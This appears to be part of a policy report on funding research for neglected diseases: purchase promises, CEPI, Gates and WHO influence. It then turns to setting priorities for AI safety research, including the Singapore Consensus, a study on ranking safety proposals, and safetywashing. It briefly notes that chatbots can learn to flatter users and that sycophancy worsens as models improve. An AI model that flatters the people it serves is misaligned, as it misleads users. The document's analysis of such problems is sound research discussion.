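2. A company promised to supply a number of doses each year for ten years, for no more than $3.50 each.
3. The donors expected poor countries to need 200 million doses a year. A company that promised a given fraction of those doses could claim the same fraction of the $1.5 billion.
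4. The company received its share as a top-up of $3.50 on each of its first doses, so it earned up to $7 for each of them.
5. When its share ran out, the top-up ended but the company still had to supply the rest at or below $3.50.

In 2010 the drug companies GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year. Each promise covered 15% of the expected need, so each company could claim $225 million in donor money, enough to top up the price of about 64 million doses. Each had to deliver 300 million doses over ten years, so about a fifth of them would earn the higher price, and the average price would be at most $4.25 a dose. *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011) describes this as the basic exchange, in which donors pay a premium at first and companies agree to a lower long-term price.

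By 2020 companies had developed three vaccines, and more than 150 million children had received one. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) estimates that the vaccines saved 700,000 lives. Some of those lives might have been saved without the promise, because Gavi, the vaccine alliance, could have bought some doses anyway.

Critics, including Médecins Sans Frontières, objected that the scheme subsidised companies for vaccines they had already developed. The timing supports this objection as far as research is concerned. GSK's vaccine won approval in Europe in March 2009, before the donors had signed the final agreements, and Pfizer's was close to approval. Both companies could expect large sales in rich countries even without the scheme, so the promise cannot have caused much of the early research on either vaccine.

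The evidence that the scheme expanded supply is stronger. Pfizer's pneumococcal vaccine reached children in Nicaragua in the same year that American regulators approved it, whereas new vaccines had often taken more than a decade to reach poor countries. Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea and had no such scheme. In the countries that Gavi supports, coverage caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. But they compared it with only one other vaccine, and rotavirus vaccination may have been slow for unrelated reasons. *Unjournal Evals*, a public review of the paper, recommends further checks on the paper's estimates.

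The third vaccine, from the Serum Institute, was the closest to an example of new research that the promise might have encouraged. It passed WHO's review at the end of 2019, and Gavi bought it for about $2 a dose. But PATH had helped develop it for a decade with money from the Gates Foundation, as it had with MenAfriVac. The promise gave the Serum Institute a market, while the partnership paid for much of the research, and it is hard to say whether either would have been enough alone.

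### CEPI: paying for vaccines before an epidemic

Vaccines for diseases that break out only occasionally have an even weaker market than vaccines for diseases that are always present, because there may be no patients for years. When the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 began, researchers had promising vaccines, but none had completed the necessary trials. In 2017 governments and foundations launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) to pay for vaccine development before outbreaks occur.

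CEPI began with WHO's list of diseases that might cause serious epidemics. Its advisers considered both the danger of each disease and the chance of making a vaccine, which CGIAR's formula had left out. For its first call for proposals, CEPI chose Lassa fever, Nipah virus and MERS, a coronavirus disease. It later added others, along with "Disease X", a name for a threat nobody has identified.

Companies and universities submit vaccine plans in response to a call for proposals, and outside experts review them. CEPI pays the winners in stages. For example, a developer receives money for laboratory and animal tests, and gets more for a human trial only if it reaches agreed milestones. Suppose ten vaccines each need $5 million for the first stage and $30 million for the second, and half of them fail the first. Paying in stages costs $200 million, while paying for everything upfront would cost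 $350 million. The contracts also set conditions on poor countries' access to the vaccines, and these conditions later became controversial.

CEPI backs several vaccines for the same disease because most will fail. If each has a probability *p* of success and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* vaccines succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each vaccine has a 20% chance of success, five vaccines give a 67% chance of at least one success, and ten give 89%. The gain from adding vaccines is smaller if they share a weakness, such as targeting the same part of a virus, so CEPI needs different approaches as well as more vaccines.

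CEPI's work is expensive. It committed $1.2 billion in 58 awards for research on high-risk pathogens other than Covid-19 between 2020 and 2025, according to *Living mapping review of global research funding for high-risk pathogens*. That is about $21 million per award. The NIH, the largest funder, committed $3.1 billion in 3,804 awards, or about $0.8 million each. Most NIH grants pay for a research project, whereas a CEPI award may have to pay for trials and manufacturing.

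Covid-19 tested whether preparing for one disease helps with another. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019, and CEPI announced its first three vaccine projects by 23 January. CEPI (2021) attributes this speed to its existing investments in MERS and in platforms, methods that developers can adapt to different diseases. CEPI was the first funder of nine Covid-19 vaccine developers.

CEPI's first three COVID-19 vaccine projects had very different results. Moderna produced one of the most successful vaccines of the pandemic. The University of Queensland abandoned its first vaccine because it caused some false positive HIV tests, and Inovio's vaccine was not approved for general use. A funder that had backed only one of the three could easily have chosen badly. But CEPI deserves only modest credit for Moderna's vaccine, because it paid to make the first trial doses and the US government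 then paid for most of the development. CEPI's early money probably saved some time, though CEPI itself is the source of the claim that it played a "key role" in getting vaccines to the world within 12 to 18 months.

CEPI's portfolio now includes more than 50 vaccine candidates and 25 investments in platforms, but few of the candidates have become approved vaccines. American regulators approved one, for the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya, in 2023, but suspended its licence in 2025 after reports of serious side effects. CEPI also helped to lead COVAX, which delivered nearly two billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine. CEPI's strategy for 2027 to 2031 will cost $3.6 billion (CEPI, 2026). When it launched the plan, CEPI had secured $1.1 billion and was asking donors for the remaining $2.5 billion.

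### What must a funder know in advance?

These mechanisms differ most in how much of the answer they require before the work starts.

| Mechanism | What the funder must know | Who pays if the research fails |
|---|---|---|
| TDR's grants | Which problems matter to the affected countries | TDR |
| Product development partnership | What patients need and roughly what they can pay | Mostly the partnership |
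| Purchase promise | What the product must do, how to test it, and what price will attract companies | The company |
| CEPI's staged contracts | Which kinds of epidemic are likely | Mostly CEPI |

A promise to buy a product once it works is attractive because donors pay nothing if the research fails and don't have to judge which scientists are right, which is hard. In 1984 the US aid agency announced a breakthrough in malaria vaccine research that it was funding, and said that a vaccine should be ready within about five years. WHO first recommended a malaria vaccine for wide use in 2021. If the agency had only promised to buy a working vaccine, its optimism would have cost it nothing.

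Companies will want payment for the risk of failure. If research costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a company needs a reward of at least *c*/*p* to break even on average. For research that costs $100 million, the reward must be at least $125 million if the chance of success is 80%, and $1 billion if it is 10%. A donor who thinks the chance is 10% when it is 80% will promise eight times too much, and one who makes the opposite mistake will promise too little to attract any company. A partnership might spend as much per success, since it has to pay for its failures, but it can start without knowing the odds and change its plans as it learns.

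The pneumococcal promise is weak evidence for using the same method on research that has barely begun, because its donors already knew that such a vaccine could work, which strains it had to cover, and roughly how much demand there would be. They mainly had to buy factory capacity. Kremer and colleagues find that the best design for a promise depends heavily on how far the product has been developed. Donors can ask for a set number of doses of a finished vaccine, but for an early idea they have to write a test that leaves room for solutions they haven't imagined and that a useless product would still fail.

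Most alignment research is closer to the early search for a sleeping sickness drug than to work on a pneumococcal vaccine. A partnership or a set of staged contracts would therefore fit it better, at least until researchers agree on a test on which a purchase promise could be based. But a partnership needs cooperation from the companies that hold the essential materials. This was easier for DNDi because Sanofi lost almost nothing by sharing a compound that had no profitable market. An AI company that gave outsiders full access to its best model would be sharing the product it depends on. When one company was reluctant, the meningitis project helped another learn the method, but an AI safety body that did the same would be helping another company build frontier models.

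## Who gained control over global-health research priorities?

Research on neglected diseases depends on a few rich donors and on companies that can take their work elsewhere. Critics have accused the Gates Foundation of taking over malaria research, donors in general of taking over the World Health Organization (WHO), and vaccine companies of weakening the rules of CEPI, the epidemic vaccine fund. These donors and companies had real influence in all three cases, but there is much weaker evidence that they controlled the priorities and used that control against the body's mission, which capture also requires.

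### The Gates Foundation and malaria research

In late 2007 Arata Kochi, the head of WHO's malaria programme, complained in a memo to WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, that the Gates Foundation was coming to dominate malaria research. Kochi accepted that its money was crucial, but argued that many leading scientists now belonged to a "cartel" whose grants were linked, which was making it hard to find independent reviewers for proposals. He also said that the foundation made its decisions through a closed process and answered only to itself for them. *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil, 2008) made the memo public after it had circulated among WHO's department heads.

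Kochi's main example was a treatment in which health workers gave infants an older malaria drug during vaccination visits at two, three and nine months. Early studies found about 25% fewer malaria cases. But each dose protected a baby for only a month, the drug could cause rare but deadly reactions, and resistance to it was growing. Kochi wrote that WHO's objections met "intense and aggressive opposition" from the foundation and the scientists it funded. In 2010, WHO recommended the treatment for parts of Africa where the drug still worked well. That decision could have resulted from either the pressure or the treatment's merits.

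Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health work, replied that it encouraged outside review and did not hold scientists captive. WHO's spokeswoman said that the memo was the view of one department and that WHO's committees also included scientists without Gates money. The committees are a reasonable safeguard for WHO's own advice, but they don't address Kochi's complaint about grants, because WHO funds little research.

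The foundation's effect on what scientists studied is easier to see. In 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria, and their foundation began to emphasise tools that stop the disease from spreading. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research* describes one of them, a vaccine that would not protect the person who received it but would stop mosquitoes from carrying the infection to others. Such a vaccine would help eradicate malaria but be much less useful to a parent who wants to protect one child. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008) reports that Kochi thought the money would do more good if spent on measures such as mosquito nets, and that hardly any experts expected malaria to disappear within a few decades.

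Without the foundation, though, there would have been far less malaria research. In the late 1990s the world spent as little as $84 million a year on it, and drug companies had largely left the field. The foundation then put in about $1.2 billion over roughly eight years, or $150 million a year. If everyone else had gone on spending $84 million, the foundation would have supplied nearly two-thirds of the total. A scientist whose idea it disliked could still have applied to the older funders, but most of the field's growth would have depended on the foundation's choices.

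Later studies looked at the Gates Foundation's influence beyond malaria. McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues (2009), in *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health*, counted 1,094 grants worth $8.95 billion between 1998 and 2007, and found that 20 organisations received 65% of the money. More than 97% of the money went to infectious diseases, according to *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* (2011).

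The foundation also pays groups that try to influence governments. *The Gates Foundation's network diplomacy in European donor countries* (2025) examines 261 grants, worth more than $400 million, for advocacy and policy work in Britain, Germany and France between 2007 and 2024. In interviews for *Private capital in a public field* (2026), several people who work in German global health said such grants had created dense networks of organisations, which the foundations' priorities indirectly shaped. This makes it harder to know what governments would have funded on their own.

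The foundation had something close to control over new malaria research. Kochi accused it of having a vested interest in seeing its own results become policy, but a funder that believes in its research will want people to use it, so this looks more like domination in good faith than capture. His complaint that scientists approved each other's proposals to protect their own grants is more serious, because it would mean they used their control of the agenda for themselves. Nobody has published the review records that could show this. The health policy expert Amir Attaran agreed with Kochi's memo, though he thought scientists were afraid of the foundation's malaria chief, not of the foundation itself.

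### Earmarked money at WHO

WHO influences research mostly through its advice, since a company or charity has little reason to develop a treatment that WHO will not recommend. Member states pay WHO assessed contributions, which are compulsory fees it can spend on anything in its budget. Governments, foundations and others also make voluntary contributions, which they usually earmark for specific purposes.

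Voluntary contributions have become more important to WHO since the 1970s. By 1994 donors were paying for separate programmes inside WHO and sitting on the committees that managed them, according to *Strengthening the WHO in the pandemic era* (2021). By 2021 about 80% of WHO's funding was outside its direct control, and 53% came from sources other than its members. Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer (2023), in *Flexibly funding WHO?*, describe concerns that this reliance on voluntary funding has distracted WHO from its own priorities and given a few wealthy donors too much power.

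When donors earmark their contributions, some work can go without money even if WHO raises most of its budget. Suppose WHO has three programmes that each need $100 million, and donors earmark $130 million for the first, $100 million for the second and $37 million for the third. WHO would have raised 89% of its budget, but the third programme would have to drop most of its work. In September 2024, WHO had in fact secured or expected 89% of its base budget for 2024–25, and 60% of that budget depended on highly earmarked contributions, according to WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025*. By May 2025, WHO was $317 million short of what it needed for that year's salaries.

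It is harder to show that donors chose badly. *One step forward, one step sideways?* reports that WHO's spending in Africa and the Western Pacific neglected chronic diseases and injuries relative to the harm they cause, and that the mismatch was worse in voluntary funding than in the regular budget. It also cites a study which found that, between 1996 and 2003, donors in general gave almost $2,500 for each year of healthy life lost to polio but only $0.58 for each year lost to acute respiratory infections. Yet polio causes little harm today partly because of earlier spending, so a donor who wants to finish eradicating it will look wasteful by this measure. Like the 10/90 gap, the comparison ignores what the money can achieve.

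WHO also may not have been able to get the same money without the conditions. Its members had long held their assessed contributions at the same dollar amount, and *The financial sustainability of the World Health Organization* (2018) reports that rich donor countries in particular had not agreed to end this policy. The realistic alternative to earmarked money may have been a smaller WHO. No single donor controlled the agenda, and as in agriculture, the damage came mostly from many donors separately choosing what to fund.

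Governments can also distort WHO's work without earmarking their contributions. *Strengthening the WHO in the pandemic era* mentions large contributors that opposed evidence-based guidance on sugar, tobacco and breast-milk substitutes for political reasons. This is closer to capture than anything in Kochi's memo, because those governments used their influence against WHO's mission. Christopher Murray, a former WHO official, cited pressure from member countries as a reason to create a separate institute to measure the world's health. The Gates Foundation paid $105 million to set it up, so it was independent of governments but depended heavily on one donor.

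The members eventually agreed to pay more. According to WHO, a working group of governments in 2022 called its funding model unsustainable and the status quo "unacceptable". The World Health Assembly, in which all members vote, adopted the group's recommendations that year. Assessed contributions would rise in steps to half of the 2022–23 base budget by 2030–31 at the latest. Members approved a 20% increase in 2023 and another in 2025.

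The United States, WHO's largest contributor, left in January 2026. WHO cut its planned base budget for 2026–27 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and lost 2,371 of the 9,401 staff it had employed at the start of 2025. These figures come from 林's *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤* (2026), on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. In September 2026 WHO's director-general said the organisation was not in crisis and that no new wave of cuts was coming, according to RIA Novosti's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026).

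Other governments have not filled the gap. China now pays the most in assessed contributions, but its voluntary donations remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In May 2025 China promised an extra $500 million over five years, but 17 months later 林 found no record of any payment. Germany plans to cut its global health budget while its assessed contribution rises only slightly, according to Sassmannshausen's *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding* (2026).

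### Companies and CEPI's access policy

CEPI began with strict rules about who should be able to afford the vaccines it funded. Its board approved them in February 2017. Legal experts from WHO, the Wellcome Trust and Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) had helped write the rules, which included enforceable commitments on prices and intellectual property. In December 2018 the board replaced them with a much shorter statement of principle.

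In March 2019 MSF, which had held a seat on CEPI's board for its first two years, publicly objected to the new policy. Its *Open letter to CEPI Board Members* (2019) argued that the policy no longer guaranteed affordable vaccines and gave donors no way to hold CEPI to account. MSF added that CEPI had never properly written the old policy into its contracts, and had abandoned it supposedly because companies were unhappy with it.

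CEPI replied that its commitment to access had not changed, but the old policy was too prescriptive and had put off potential partners, according to CIDRAP's *MSF questions affordable access to CEPI-supported vaccines*. Its board kept the new policy. Devex's *Battle over CEPI's access to vaccines policy deepens* quotes an MSF adviser's complaint that the board's two-page response contained "zero detail".

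The two sides largely agreed that the board made the decision and that companies' reluctance was an important reason for it. They disagreed about whether CEPI could have found enough partners under the old rules. Nobody can check this, because CEPI hardly tried those rules.

Whether a company accepts such rules depends on what else it could do with its vaccine. Suppose CEPI offers $20 million on condition that the company sells cheaply to poor countries. For Lassa fever, which few rich buyers worry about, the condition might cost the company $5 million in sales, so it accepts. For a pandemic vaccine, the same condition might cost $500 million, and rich governments are offering money without that condition, so the company refuses.

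The Covid-19 contracts mostly fit this pattern. CEPI commissioned the O'Neill Institute at Georgetown University to review 28 agreements with 17 partners (CEPI, 2022). CEPI got its best access terms from universities and from smaller, newer companies. It split many deals into two steps. The first provided money quickly and left most access terms for later, and the second provided more money under stricter terms. Moderna signed a first-step agreement in January 2020, but the review lists no second-step agreement with it. Some of CEPI's people defended this approach, arguing that any working vaccine would help the world. Others thought CEPI could have demanded at least modest concessions at the start.

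The review's best example of success is the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine, which CEPI supported early. By November 2021 manufacturers had supplied two billion doses, about two-thirds of them to poorer countries, but only about 175 million of those two billion doses went through the COVAX scheme. The review is also less independent than it looks, because CEPI's staff arranged all the interviews and the reviewers spoke only to CEPI's own people.

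Whether the companies captured CEPI depends partly on what its mission was. *Finding equipoise* (Huneycutt, Lurie and colleagues, 2020), in which CEPI's own leaders defend the new policy, describes the mission as getting vaccines developed where market incentives fail. If the old rules were driving companies away, relaxing them served that mission. MSF thought CEPI had also promised affordable vaccines, and relaxing the rules put that promise at risk. Either way, the companies could change CEPI's policy without controlling its board, because they could refuse to sign. Frontier AI companies, which have many other sources of money, could do the same to a safety fund.

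### The attempt to make funding compulsory

Donors can stop giving whenever they like, so in 2012 a group of 20 experts appointed through WHO proposed making research funding compulsory. After comparing more than 100 proposals, it recommended a binding convention requiring every country to spend at least 0.01% of its national income on research into the health needs of developing countries. A country with an income of $1 trillion would spend at least $100 million a year. The group's chairs expected the convention to double existing spending (Røttingen and Chamas, 2012, *A New Deal for Global Health R&D?*).

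Countries would also pool some of the money, and researchers would make their results free for others to use. Manufacturers could then compete to sell the drugs cheaply, because the public would already have paid for the research. Røttingen and Chamas wanted a binding agreement because voluntary ones commit governments to little, which makes them easy to sign.

The proposal met several objections at the World Health Assembly in May 2012 and at further talks in November:

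- An official from a rich country called a convention unnecessary, expensive and slow, and doubted that it would work when countries did not fully comply with WHO's existing agreements. New (2012), in *World Health Assembly*, reports that rich countries also worried about long negotiations over a system not based on patents.
- The United States reportedly thought the plan had more to do with transferring technology and supplying medicines than with gaps in research.
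- Several European governments did not want to make binding financial commitments during an economic crisis.
- African governments showed little enthusiasm, possibly because they would have had to pay too.

MSF blamed the United States, Japan and a European Union led by France, according to the medical journal CMAJ, but the opposition was broader. The chair of the November talks came from Thailand, which strongly supported a convention, but he concluded that most members opposed one for the time being. Hermann (2012), in *WHO Members Agree On "Strategic Work Plan" On Health R&D*, quotes him as saying that he had "measured carefully".

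The United States resisted the convention even though it was the only country already spending more than 0.01%. The convention would have made other countries pay more for research that the United States was already supporting. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), which campaigned for the convention, argued that it would have cost the United States nothing and that the government was protecting drug companies' business model. KEI was not neutral, but if money wasn't the obstacle, the changes to how companies profit from research probably were. The United States might have accepted a convention that dealt only with funding more easily, but that would not have satisfied the Europeans.

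Instead of the convention, governments agreed to pay for a few demonstration projects and set up an observatory to track health research. The projects grew out of a European proposal to start with two or three diseases. KFF noted at the time that campaigners had complained that WHO's panel chose unambitious projects. In January 2015 Britain and the United States urged new donors to pay for the work, according to KEI.

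Few gained control over global-health research priorities. The table shows the funding position in September 2016, in millions of dollars, from *WHO-Led Efforts To Boost R&D In Neglected Diseases Jeopardised By Funding Gap* (Saez, 2017).

| Projects and observatory, 2014–17 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Needed | 85.00 |
| Given to the projects | 7.17 |
| Given or promised to the observatory | 2.26 |
| Norwegian and Swiss matching grants | 1.18 |
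| Swiss matching money still waiting for developing countries to contribute | 1.40 |
| Missing | 72.99 |

Norway and Switzerland had offered 50 cents for every dollar from a developing country, but more than half of that money was still unused. In January 2017 the United States suggested that WHO might have to drop the projects if it could not fund them. Saez's *Health R&D Still Underfunded* (2017) reports that in May WHO announced that a South African project to develop a single-dose malaria cure would end unfinished. Thailand had warned in 2012 that voluntary money for such programmes was unpredictable and did not last.

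Researchers are still proposing a common fund. *Investing in a global pooled-funding mechanism for late-stage clinical trials* (2023) makes the economic case for one and estimates that diseases of poverty cause 13.8% of the global disease burden but receive 1.34% of global spending on health research.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Unrestricted money has the best record. It let CGIAR's plant breeders work for a decade at a time, and WHO's regular budget matched the burden of disease better than its earmarked funds did. But unrestricted money protects a body only while its members pay. When governments were slower to pay their assessed contributions in 2024–25, WHO became more dependent on earmarked money, and when the United States left, WHO lost both the US assessed contribution and US donations. A body therefore also needs reserves, or a limit on how much of its income comes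 from any one country.

Rules on conflicts of interest are useful but narrow. Under the Gates Foundation's policy, an employee who also sits on the board of a group seeking a grant must disclose this and stay out of the decision. Where that isn't possible, a manager can approve the decision instead. No such rule would have settled Kochi's complaint, which was about outside scientists who depended on the same donor.

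Donors can also give through the WHO Foundation, a separate charity that raises money for WHO. It has taken donations from drug and medical device companies, according to *Who funds the WHO Foundation?* (2025). About 56% of what the foundation received up to 2023 was for its own running costs.

Published priorities have achieved less than their supporters hoped. WHO (2012) found no accepted best method for setting them. *The mismatch between the health research and development (R&D) that is needed* points out that the Global Forum for Health Research, which publicised the 10/90 gap, tracked spending for years but never produced a full list of the research the world needed. A published list helps outsiders notice neglected diseases, but it doesn't fund research on them. Even the data can depend on a powerful donor. In 2012, the Gates Foundation was paying for the G-FINDER survey.

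Giving users a seat on a governing body works better when they have some power there. MSF helped to write CEPI's first access policy and spoke against the change at a board meeting in October 2018, but the board went ahead. CEPI later set up a board committee to check the access terms of every funding agreement, which made MSF cautiously optimistic in March 2020. The O'Neill Institute's review credited the committee with helping to keep CEPI committed to access during the pandemic, but suggested adding a member from a charity or campaign group because governments and businesses already had plenty of representation. Sam Halabi, who led the review, told Devex in *CEPI external review recommends civil society and LMIC representatives* that such groups should have more say at every level of CEPI's work.

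## Can experts agree on which AI safety research matters most?

Researchers from rival countries and companies have agreed on a long list of AI safety topics worth studying, but not on which of them matter most. When experienced researchers compare individual proposals, they often disagree about which is better. An international fund could therefore get a list of eligible topics from experts fairly easily, but it would have to make most of the hard funding choices itself.

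### What the Singapore Consensus covers

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for technical research on AI safety. Their discussions led to the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), the first edition of the Singapore list. Its eight-member planning committee included Dawn Song and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report. Other contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and government safety institutes in Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They took part as individuals, so the list does not commit their employers or governments to anything.

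The committee combined the International AI Safety Report with about a dozen earlier lists of priorities, including some by AI companies. It sent a draft to everyone attending and revised it over several rounds of comments, looking for points of broad agreement and trying to include the topics that different groups suggested. This is a good way to avoid missing topics, but nobody had to rank them by importance.

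The list has three areas:

- Assessment is about finding out how dangerous a system is. It includes tests for dangerous capabilities, and secure facilities where outside auditors could examine a model without being able to steal it.
- Development is about deciding how a system should behave, building it, and checking that it behaves that way. For example, a chatbot that learns from users' approval may learn to flatter them, so researchers need better ways to specify what they want.
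- Control is about watching a system once it exists and stepping in when something goes wrong. It includes off-switches, incident reports and ways for weaker AI models to supervise stronger ones.

The *Singapore Consensus* also identifies research that rivals might want to share, such as reports of serious AI incidents, just as competing aircraft makers share accident data. An international body may find this the most practical part of the list, because its members are more likely to fund work that they don't mind their rivals having. But research that is easy to share will not necessarily reduce risk the most.

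### Dividing $100 million

Suppose a fund has $100 million and only this list to guide it. The list contains no ranks, costs or chances of success. The fund could divide the money equally among the headings, but the amounts would depend on which headings it counted. The table shows the amounts, in millions of dollars, for three ways of counting.

| Rule | Assessment | Development | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
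| Equal amounts for the 3 areas | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Equal amounts for the 13 headings one level down | 54 | 23 | 23 |
| Equal amounts for the 25 smallest numbered headings | 32 | 48 | 20 |

Development gets more than twice as much under the last rule as under the second, only because the writers split that area into smaller pieces. CGIAR's ranking formula also used arbitrary weights, but it started from measured quantities such as farm output and poverty.

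The headings also change between editions. The 2026 edition adds one on how society can withstand failures and misuse. If the fund treated it as a fourth area, funding for each of the other three would drop from $33 million to $25 million, even if their problems were as serious as before.

The list does contain some hints about gaps. It describes current measurements of AI risk as imprecise and hard to repeat, and cites a survey that found too little work on "model organisms", AI models that researchers deliberately give a fault so they can study it. But dividing the $100 million differently would not close the gap in access to models that the International AI Safety Report 2026 describes, because the companies decide who gets access.

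A funder can also pick a gap itself. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, decided that tests of AI capabilities were falling behind the role policymakers expected them to play, and invited proposals to improve them. It expected most grants to be between $200,000 and $5 million. At that size, $100 million would pay for 20 to 500 projects, so a funder that has chosen a topic still has to compare many proposals.

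### How often do experts prefer the same proposal?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could judge safety proposals as well as experienced researchers do. They first had to find out how much the researchers agreed with each other.

1. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions.
2. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence. Four of them scored each proposal.
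3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both scores and the scores were at least two points apart. After they limited how often any one proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained.
5. AI models then tried to predict which proposal in each pair the researcher had preferred.

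The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. The others did no better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would have been right 77% of the time, or 83% when counting only the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

A fund should therefore not let models like these rank its applications, however good they are at other work. The test is too small to support much more than that, since each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but apparently did worse than chance on the 18 whose proposals answered the same question, perhaps because models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered its question.

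The human results matter more for grant selection. The 77% figure makes them look better than they were because it covers only the clearest cases. The table shows the percentage of the time that researchers agreed with colleagues outside their discussion, before the clearest cases were selected.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56 | 46 |
| Medium | 49 | 42 |
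| Strong | 59 | 68 |
| All | 53 | 49 |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance, and talking to one colleague did not bring them closer to the others. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for the judgements that researchers still felt strongly about after discussion, which made up less than a fifth of the comparisons.

Baig and colleagues also used transcripts of the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. About 37% of the disagreements had causes that a better process might fix, such as confusing text, a researcher misreading the proposal, or a researcher not knowing of earlier work. Another 44% were about how well a technique would work or how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success, which more careful reading would not settle.

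Low agreement does not mean that reviewers are useless. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each reviewer independently picks it with probability *a*. Two reviewers then agree with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

Agreement of 53% would mean that each reviewer is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% would mean about 87%. If five reviewers who are each right 62% of the time voted, the majority would be right about 72% of the time, provided their mistakes were independent. If all five share a wrong belief about future AI systems, they will agree more often, and the majority will be wrong where that belief misleads them.

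Real applications might also be easier to judge. One model wrote all the proposals in the study, and Baig and colleagues had already filtered them for quality, so they probably varied less in quality than a fund's applications would. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Even so, a fund would be wise to use reviewers mainly to reject weak proposals and pick the few that everyone likes. For the rest, small first grants or even a lottery might work about as well as a precise ranking.

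### When safety research makes models more capable

Before comparing proposals, a fund has to decide whether each one is safety research. This is difficult because some methods make a model both easier to supervise and more capable.

Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems when their work is too difficult for people to check. One approach is to grade every step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer, so that a supervisor can spot a bad step. But a company can also use the grades to train the model, which can make it much more capable. If a maths problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 90% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 35% of the time. If training raises that 90% to 95%, it solves the problem about 60% of the time.

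In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) observed that people were increasingly using the term "scalable oversight" for work of this kind on maths. They define safetywashing as presenting an advance in capabilities as an advance in safety, with or without intent to mislead. To find out where this could happen, they measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) correlated with models' general ability.

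1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as maths, medicine and general knowledge.
2. They combined the 12 scores into one capabilities score, using the weighted sum along which the models differed most. This single number captured about 71% of the variation between models.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

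The table gives some of the results. A higher score on a benchmark always means a safer model.

| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Answering hard science questions, used in oversight research (GPQA) | 0.78 |
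| Treating social groups alike in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's opinions back (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so the first four safety benchmarks followed capabilities at least as closely as many capability benchmarks did. About half of all the safety benchmarks followed capabilities closely. If larger models avoid misconceptions anyway, a grant to reduce them may add little. Sycophancy was a better target, because it became worse as models improved.

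These results cover models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3, and the correlations may be different now. They also compare models with each other, which doesn't test any particular safety method. A new technique might make one model more truthful without making it more capable. A comparison of 26 models wouldn't reveal that, but researchers can check by applying the technique to a single model and measuring both effects. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to stop doing such checks once a benchmark becomes popular, because using a stronger model is an easy way to get a better score. Their study also left out areas without established benchmarks, such as finding hidden faults in models, so a fund that relied on correlations would have no guidance there.

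Later work has not solved the problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten alignment failures while largely preserving a model's general capability. Requiring preserved capability stops an agent from making a model safe by making it useless, but the agent can still make the model safer and more capable at once. In their definition of capabilities work, discussed earlier, Westover and Sheffield gave up on sorting activities by their actual effects. Some proposed compute rules would avoid part of the problem by requiring companies to publish the research they count as safety work.

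*TASTE* had the same problem. Another LessWrong reader objected that Anthropic could use the benchmark to improve its models' general research judgement. One of the benchmark's creators replied that skill at judging safety proposals might not carry over to other research, but accepted that it could carry over more in future.

A large safety fund could encourage safetywashing. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have a reason to describe capabilities work as safety work when they apply for grants. A fund could make this harder by asking applicants to measure how their method changes both safety and capabilities in the same model. It might still pay for a method that improves both, but it would know about the capabilities gain.

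### Why the rankings differ

Some researchers would start with present harms, such as deepfakes and invasions of privacy. Others worry more that people will lose control of AI systems and have no clear way to regain it. In 2025 the *Singapore Consensus* reported broad agreement that the systems of the time could not cause such a loss of control, but no agreement about the next several years. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

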